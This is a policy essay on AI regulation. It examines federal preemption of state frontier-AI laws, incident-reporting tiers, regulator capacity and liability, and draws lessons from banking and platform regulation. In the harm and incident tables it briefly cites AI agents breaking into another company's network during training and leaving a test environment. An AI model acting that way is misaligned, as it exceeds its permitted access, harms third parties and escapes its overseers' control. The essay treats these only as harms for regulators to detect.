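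The same bill would make licensed independent verification organizations, which would assess the largest developers' precautions, immune from claims under state and federal law when a catastrophic risk materialises. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Injured patients could therefore not recover damages from an assessor that was merely careless, though they could still sue the developer. This immunity would displace ordinary state negligence law, but it appears in section 5 rather than in the section on state laws.

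### The case for a single national standard

Supporters of a single standard argue that companies shouldn't have to follow a different AI law in each state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made this case at a panel on 1 December. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he described laws that require age checks but restrict the personal information companies could use to perform them. He also worried that states would define AI products differently. He thought the costs would be especially heavy for small businesses, and that some services might leave states where compliance was too hard.

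These are real problems, but they mostly concern rules for current systems. The FRONTIER Act would leave state age-check and privacy laws in place, so it wouldn't fix the problem in Schruers's best example. The three state frontier laws are similar, so they conflict much less. The cost to small firms is a weak reason to displace these laws, which mainly bind a few rich companies. It is a better reason to amend a law like AB 2013, which has no exemption for small developers.

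The best-known cost estimate comes from CCIA, whose chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws did not slow adoption, more than 90% of the saving would disappear. The estimate also predates the FRONTIER Act and does not show what companies would save if Congress displaced only three frontier laws.

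Bullock's more persuasive argument for federal law concerns regulatory capacity. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and developers choose and pay their auditors. He expects auditors to compete for business by being undemanding. A federal department could license auditors, set minimum standards and reject empty safety frameworks. He says that xAI meets California's requirements with a minimal document and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

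This is a good reason for a federal frontier law, but it doesn't require Congress to displace stronger state laws. Butler told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Companies would then have a common standard in practice, and courts could handle direct conflicts between state and federal law as they usually do.

### The case against displacing state law

The most basic objection is that Congress may remove state rules and then fail to keep up. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, criticised a three-year limit like the one in the June draft, telling the panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". But the June draft's limit had an advantage, because the federal duties on transparency and audits would have expired along with the freeze on state laws. Trahan's office argued that the deadline would force Congress to return to the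 subject. If Congress did nothing, the states could legislate again.

The FRONTIER Act has no such deadline for preemption, and it could create gaps in at least three ways:

- Section 9 has no start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would have a year before they had to publish a federal safety framework or hire an auditor. California's existing duties might lapse in the meantime.
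- The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If dangerous models became cheaper to build, only Congress could extend the duties to their developers.
- The ban on state reporting rules covers any AI developer, while the federal duty to report covers only frontier developers. If thieves copied a small laboratory's pathogen-design model, the federal bill wouldn't require a report and might stop a state from requiring one.

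Congress could fix all of these by limiting preemption to developers with a federal duty and delaying it until that duty begins.

Opponents also worry about how courts would read the bill. It defines an AI developer as anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, except a company that is solely a deployer. An employer that trained its own small ranking model would be a developer. The savings clause for deployers protects only laws that impose no duties on developers over matters such as training and evaluation, so it might not protect a state duty to test that model for bias. But the state wouldn't need the savings clause, because section 9(b) displaces only laws in the three areas. A broad definition of "developer" is much more dangerous in a bill like the June draft, which covered the development of every model.

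In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the draft's freeze in court. Their warning is plausible because Colorado delayed enforcing its 2024 law during xAI's lawsuit. Even a weak preemption argument can help a company if a state can't afford a long case or would rather amend its law.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That criticism is fair, and it also applies to the FRONTIER Act within its three areas. Her claim that the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing goes too far, because the draft includes savings clauses and new duties for developers. The narrower July text won over some critics, including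 the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

A floor would answer most of these objections but raise a new question about what makes a state law "more protective". Suppose the federal law required every frontier developer to report an incident within 15 days, while a state required only the largest to report, but within three days. The state's deadline is shorter, but the federal law covers more companies. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it might strike down the state's deadline. If it compared them duty by duty, the largest developers would have to meet the three-day deadline. The federal statute could settle this by letting states enforce any duty that a company can meet without breaking federal law.

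### The bill after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Coverage of the bill in late November mentions neither a hearing nor a floor vote. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

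The elections on 3 November gave Democrats both houses of Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They also cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. Her revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would also make federal standards a floor.

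Congress is therefore less likely to trade away state protections than it was in June, but a federal frontier law may also be harder to pass. A floor gives companies little relief from state laws, which was what supporters of preemption mainly wanted from the bargain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. President Trump could also veto the bill, since he called in his framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and states could exceed a floor. If no bill passes, the three state frontier laws and the states' other AI laws will stay in force, but no federal regulator will be able to license auditors or stop a dangerous model under a law written for that purpose.

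## How lawmakers can keep both sets of rules working

A government can have rules for both frontier AI and current systems and still protect people badly. A harm may fall outside both regulators' authority. A vendor may never learn what a developer's tests found, or an agency required to act may have no staff to do the work. Lawmakers have fairly ordinary remedies, most of which other industries have tried with mixed results.

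### Map each harm to a responsible party and a regulator

A government can find gaps and duplicated duties by listing harms, who could prevent each one, and which regulator would handle it. This is most useful for harms that are serious but not catastrophic, because frontier laws mostly leave them out and sector regulators might not see them as their job. The list has to include companies other than the developer and the deployer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) also counts firms that supply training data, sites that host models, and companies that modify someone else's model.

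| Harm | Who could prevent it | Who would handle it now | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's agent breaks into another company's network during training, and nobody is injured | The developer | In California, probably no AI regulator | Gap |
| An attacker uses a model against one hospital and injures five patients | The developer and the hospital | Police and health regulators | The developer has no clear duty under SB 53 to report it |
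| A chatbot encourages self-harm among dozens of adults in separate homes | The company that runs the chatbot, and the developer | State attorneys general and the courts | Nobody has to connect the cases |
| A bank's AI system refuses loans to members of one ethnic group | The bank and its vendor | In the EU, financial supervisors, equality bodies and later AI authorities | Possible double reporting |

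Something like the break-in during training happened to Hugging Face. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes California's list of reportable incidents, which counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer would have to report a break-in that injured or killed no one only if it came under the list's exception for deceptive models.

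The EU has tried to prevent double reporting by banks. Financial firms already report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Under the draft in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), they would also have to report an incident under the AI Act only if it involved fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. But A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the draft doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. The draft would therefore not help much if the discrimination came from the underlying model.

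A gap in regulation doesn't always call for a new law. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that American regulators responsible for medicines, consumer protection and road safety can already use their recall and enforcement powers against unsafe or deceptive AI products. But these regulators often lack information about where the problems are.

A map that matches harms to regulators can also make a problem look solved when it isn't. Being listed doesn't oblige a regulator to act, and if two companies could prevent the same harm, each may wait for the other. Legislators could name a default regulator for any harm missing from the map and have officials revise the map after every serious incident.

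### Pass test results from developers to employers

An employer can't allow for a model's weaknesses if only the developer knows about them. Article 53 of the AI Act deals with this partly by requiring developers to share information. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, they must keep technical documentation that includes the model's evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. They must also give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems.

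The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that developers must give vendors. It includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the inputs it accepts and the kinds of data used in training, but not test results. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the information to give vendors a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a vendor can argue that it needs the relevant results. A developer might reply that it has supplied everything on the list and that the rest is a trade secret. ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* helps a little, because developers that sign the code commit to keeping their documentation current and passing relevant parts to vendors.

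For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with software and compliance staff at an Italian bank to study how this affects hiring. In the system they examine, another company's model extracts facts from CVs and helps score applicants and draw up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. If the developer's tests showed that the model often misreads dates on CVs with a gap in employment, that information would help the employer.

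1. The developer tells the vendor how often the error occurs and which CVs it affects.
2. The vendor tests its own tool on pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap. It adds a check and describes any remaining weakness in its instructions to the employer.
3. The employer has a recruiter read every CV with a gap before looking at the score.
4. The employer compares how often applicants with and without gaps reach the shortlist. If a difference remains that the job doesn't justify, it stops using the score and tells the vendor, which can go back to the developer.

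If the developer doesn't share its results, the recruiter sees only a low score and can't tell whether the applicant is weak or the system misread a date. Punzi and colleagues conclude that employers can struggle to oversee the system meaningfully when they lack technical information.

Information can also lose accuracy as it passes from one company to the next. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a company that has to explain its system's predictions but can't examine the models it bought. It has to base its explanation on its suppliers' explanations, and the result can become less and less reliable. Developers also have good reason to withhold some results, such as the exact wording that defeats a model's safeguards. And a vendor that has warned an employer about a flaw may try to use the warning as an excuse for not fixing it.

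In the EU, vendors of hiring tools can already get the documents, but their duty under the Act to use them to test their tools has been postponed, as *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) also notes. Article 53 lets the Commission amend the annex as technology develops, so in the meantime it could improve the documents by adding error rates by language and by group for models that vendors use in recruitment, credit or education.

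### Collect incident reports in one place, at several levels

Incident reports about frontier AI and current systems now go to different offices. Under the AI Act, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports about systemic-risk models go to the AI Office. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says nobody has a duty to combine them. The Act also mostly leaves out near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't.

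Combining reports can reveal a problem that individual companies would miss. Suppose 40 companies run chatbots on the same model, and each normally receives two reports of self-harm a month. After an update, each receives three. If the reports are independent, the monthly number at one company will usually vary by about 1.4 (the square root of two) through chance alone, so the company couldn't tell whether one extra report was due to chance. Across all 40 companies, the total rises from 80 to 120, while chance usually changes it by only about nine. Only an office that received all the reports would see this rise of 40, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

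*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that European financial rules require firms to add together computer incidents with the same root cause when deciding whether the problem is large enough to report. A similar rule for AI would let a hundred separate suicides count as one serious incident if they shared a root cause in one model.

An AI reporting system could have four levels. The deadlines in this illustration are close to those in existing laws.

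| Level | Example | Duty to report | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | An agent leaves its test environment, and staff stop it before it reaches anyone | Voluntary, with protection from penalties | Analysts look for patterns and publish them without names |
| Limited harm | A hiring tool wrongly rejects a group of applicants | Short report within 15 days | The sector regulator decides whether to investigate |
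| Serious harm | An attack disables a hospital's network | Report within two or three days, with details to follow | The sector regulator and the frontier regulator investigate together |
| Catastrophe, or imminent danger of one | A model helps someone begin making a pathogen | Report within 24 hours | Emergency response |

Near misses are worth collecting because there are so many of them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) review incident reporting in nine American industries and cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents are similar, a system that records only disasters will miss most of the incidents that could have warned of them.

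People are less willing to report a mistake to someone who can fine them for it, which is why Wei and Heim found that few systems are used both to learn from mistakes and to punish them. American aviation solved this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect voluntary reports. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator mostly can't use the reports to penalise anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the rail regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. AI developers may be just as reluctant, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models.

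A single system for AI should probably have one place to send reports, with different rules for different levels. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center works roughly this way, taking reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passing each to the right agency. Gailmard and colleagues would at first require reports only of severe, narrowly defined events. They would also use existing systems where possible, so a fault in an AI medical device would be reported to the medicines regulator. Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking for more supporting documents as severity increases, which would keep minor incidents easy to report.

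Vague or narrow definitions let companies avoid reporting. Some American states, for example, didn't require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies used this exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a finding that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

The opposite danger is that regulators receive many reports that nobody can interpret. Mengesha and colleagues warn that reports can increase because a system has become more harmful, because more people use it, or because the press has become interested. They searched a public database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 2025 entries represented about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations, since some covered whole groups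 of users. An office that counted entries would badly misjudge the size of the problem. Regulators therefore also need companies to report how many people use each system.

Investigators need activity logs and system information to find the cause of an incident, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack them. CSET recommends an investigative safety board to find the root causes of significant incidents. Lau and colleagues report that members of the House of Representatives formed an AI caucus in November 2026 that plans to assess the causes of incidents with help from industry contacts. A caucus can inform Congress quickly, but the main reason to create a board by statute is that a caucus can't compel a company to hand over its logs.

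### Give sector regulators money and access to a testing body

Caputo expects frontier rules to let sector regulators concentrate on what they do best, but those regulators still need staff and technical help. A regulator that knows employment law, for example, may have nobody who can test a hiring tool. Gailmard and colleagues found that after Biden's executive order told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, many gave the title to someone who already had a demanding job. Most state legislatures have no technical advisers of their own.

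Lawmakers could give each sector regulator a separate AI budget that ministers couldn't move to frontier work. They could also set up a shared testing body to supply skills that would be too expensive for each regulator to duplicate. For example, if an equality regulator suspected that a hiring tool was biased, it could ask the testing body to run thousands of pairs of CVs through the tool, with each pair differing only in a trait such as sex or race. The regulator would then decide whether the results showed a breach of the law.

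American cybersecurity has a comparable arrangement. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency looks for weaknesses in the networks of other federal agencies, which still run those networks themselves. It has helped them fix more than 25 million weaknesses, according to Gailmard and colleagues. But its budget was almost $3 billion, while the American AI Safety Institute had $10 million in 2024.

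The most likely problem is that sector regulators will have to wait too long for tests. A testing body whose staff joined to study pathogens may treat a request about credit scoring as a distraction, much as Britain's institute readily dropped its work on bias. A statute could reserve a share of the body's capacity, perhaps a quarter, for sector regulators and require it to publish how long they wait. Fees from industry could pay for some of the work, though a regulator that depends on a few large companies for its income may be reluctant to upset them. Schuett and colleagues want governments to build regulatory capacity urgently, even if their first rules are only broad principles, because applying such principles requires people who can judge whether a company has met them.

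### Stop frontier compliance from defeating ordinary claims

A developer that has met every frontier duty may argue in court that it did all the law required. If the court agreed, a family suing over a chatbot could lose because the developer had published a good plan for preventing pandemics. Lawmakers can avoid this by stating in the frontier law that compliance is no defence to claims under other laws. SB 813 instead lets courts consider an audit without treating it as conclusive.

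American experience suggests that such a sentence helps but may not be enough. The federal car safety law states that meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from ordinary liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court nevertheless blocked a lawsuit over a car without a driver's airbag, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between kinds of restraint. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it let a patient sue over a drug warning label that the federal regulator had approved. A frontier law would be less likely to block lawsuits, as in *Geier*, if it also stated that approval of a developer's safety framework sets only a minimum.

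The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the company followed the rules, the court doesn't presume that the product was free of defects. The directive covers injuries and damaged property but not discrimination, so it won't help a job applicant rejected because of discrimination.

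Under this remedy, companies may put less effort into compliance because it earns them no protection. Courts can preserve some of the incentive by treating good safety work as evidence of care, as long as it concerns the harm in question. Incident reports need separate treatment. Several American reporting systems give people who report voluntarily protection from some lawsuits or penalties. A legislature could similarly bar the use of voluntary near-miss reports as evidence in court, while leaving victims free to sue over the event and prove it by other means.

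### Review both sets of rules on the same dates

Frontier rules tend to go out of date, while rules for current systems may never take effect, as happened with Colorado's 2024 law. Legislators could deal with both problems by regularly reviewing the two sets of rules together. Gailmard and colleagues favour review dates, expiry dates and powers for agencies to update definitions. They cite California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times, for example to cover biometric data. Schuett and colleagues expect frontier regulation to start with principles and become more specific as regulators learn, which would also require revising the rules.

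A joint progress report could list, for each set of rules, how many inspectors the government has hired, what guidance it has published, how many complaints it has received and how long cases take. A minister with 40 people working on frontier models and none on AI hiring tools would then have to defend that choice in public. The report should also cover results, since an agency can publish a lot of guidance without helping anyone. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) takes a similar approach to disclosure laws and gives its top grade only to places that also have reporting on implementation, guidance and supervision.

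Expiry dates are riskier than review dates. The thousands of employers affected by a law against discriminatory AI could end it by blocking its renewal, whereas they would have to win a vote to repeal it. For rules that haven't taken effect, lawmakers could add a fallback duty that applies from the original date if technical standards are late. Vendors of hiring tools, for example, would have to compare results for men and women and keep the figures. This would have given European applicants some protection during the delay to December 2027, though vendors would have complained, with some justification, that nobody had told them which method to use.

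### How consumer protection fared beside rules for the largest banks

Since the 2008 financial crisis, banking law has combined extra duties for the largest firms with rules for everyone. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act put stricter requirements on large American banks, including plans for an orderly failure. It also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces rules on mortgages, credit cards and other products.

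Consumer protection had suffered more under the earlier arrangement, in which the Federal Reserve supervised banks' financial soundness and could also ban unfair mortgage practices. It had held that power since 1994 but issued no broad rules until 2008. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis called the Federal Reserve's failure to stop toxic mortgages pivotal. This is fairly strong evidence against leaving everyday harms to a regulator with a larger mission. It also shows how individual harms can add up, since unfair loans helped cause the crisis.

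The new bureau had its own staff and received its money from the Federal Reserve rather than through yearly votes in Congress. By early 2025 it had won consumers about $21 billion in compensation, cancelled debts and other relief. It also acted against the largest banks, fining Wells Fargo $100 million in 2016 because employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. The regulator responsible for the bank's soundness later admitted that for years it had missed warnings about the bank's sales practices.

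The rules for the largest banks therefore don't seem to have crowded out consumer protection. The bureau's serious trouble came from political opponents. Independent funding protected it from ordinary budget fights, but in 2025 that didn't stop the Trump administration from trying to dismiss most of its staff, or Congress from cutting the maximum it could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half.

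The comparison with Dodd-Frank has limits. Congress passed that law just after a disaster that had hurt both homeowners and the financial system, so the two sets of rules had the same political support. Frontier AI has had no such disaster. American consumer credit law was also more than 40 years old by then, while many rules on automated decisions haven't taken effect yet. And a bank's size is a better guide to the damage its failure could do than a developer's revenue is to the danger of its models. But size is an imperfect guide too. Silicon Valley Bank was too small to face the strictest rules, yet when it failed in 2023 regulators had to take emergency measures to protect the wider system.

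### How general rules fared beside duties for the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer match because it regulates technology companies in layers. All online platforms except the smallest must handle complaints and explain why they remove a user's post. Platforms above the 45-million-user threshold must also assess systemic risks every year, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission supervises these extra duties and charges the platforms a fee to cover the cost. National authorities do most of the supervision of smaller platforms.

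Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the general rules fell behind those for the largest platforms. Duties for the first group of very large platforms began in August 2023, and the rest of the act applied from February 2024. By May 2025 the Commission had opened cases against several of the largest platforms. But five countries, including Spain and Poland, still hadn't appointed a national authority or given it the powers it needed, and the Commission referred them to the EU's Court of Justice. Users with complaints about small platforms in those countries had little official help.

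National governments caused most of this delay, and the Commission's work on large platforms didn't prevent them from passing the necessary laws. National authorities were slow under the AI Act too. Lawmakers could set up and fund these authorities first, since that takes longest.

The extra duties for large platforms also helped with everyday harms. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos, after the Commission raised concerns that it could be addictive, especially for children. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts it had verified. The Commission based that part of the fine on a ban on deceptive design that is not limited to very large platforms.

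Frontier regulators can't easily copy the Digital Services Act's approach, because the Act counts harm to children and to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that large platforms must assess, while California's frontier law doesn't cover those harms. The number of users is also a sensible threshold for platforms, whose harm depends largely on how many people they reach, but a small company's AI model could help someone make a pathogen even if that person were its only user.
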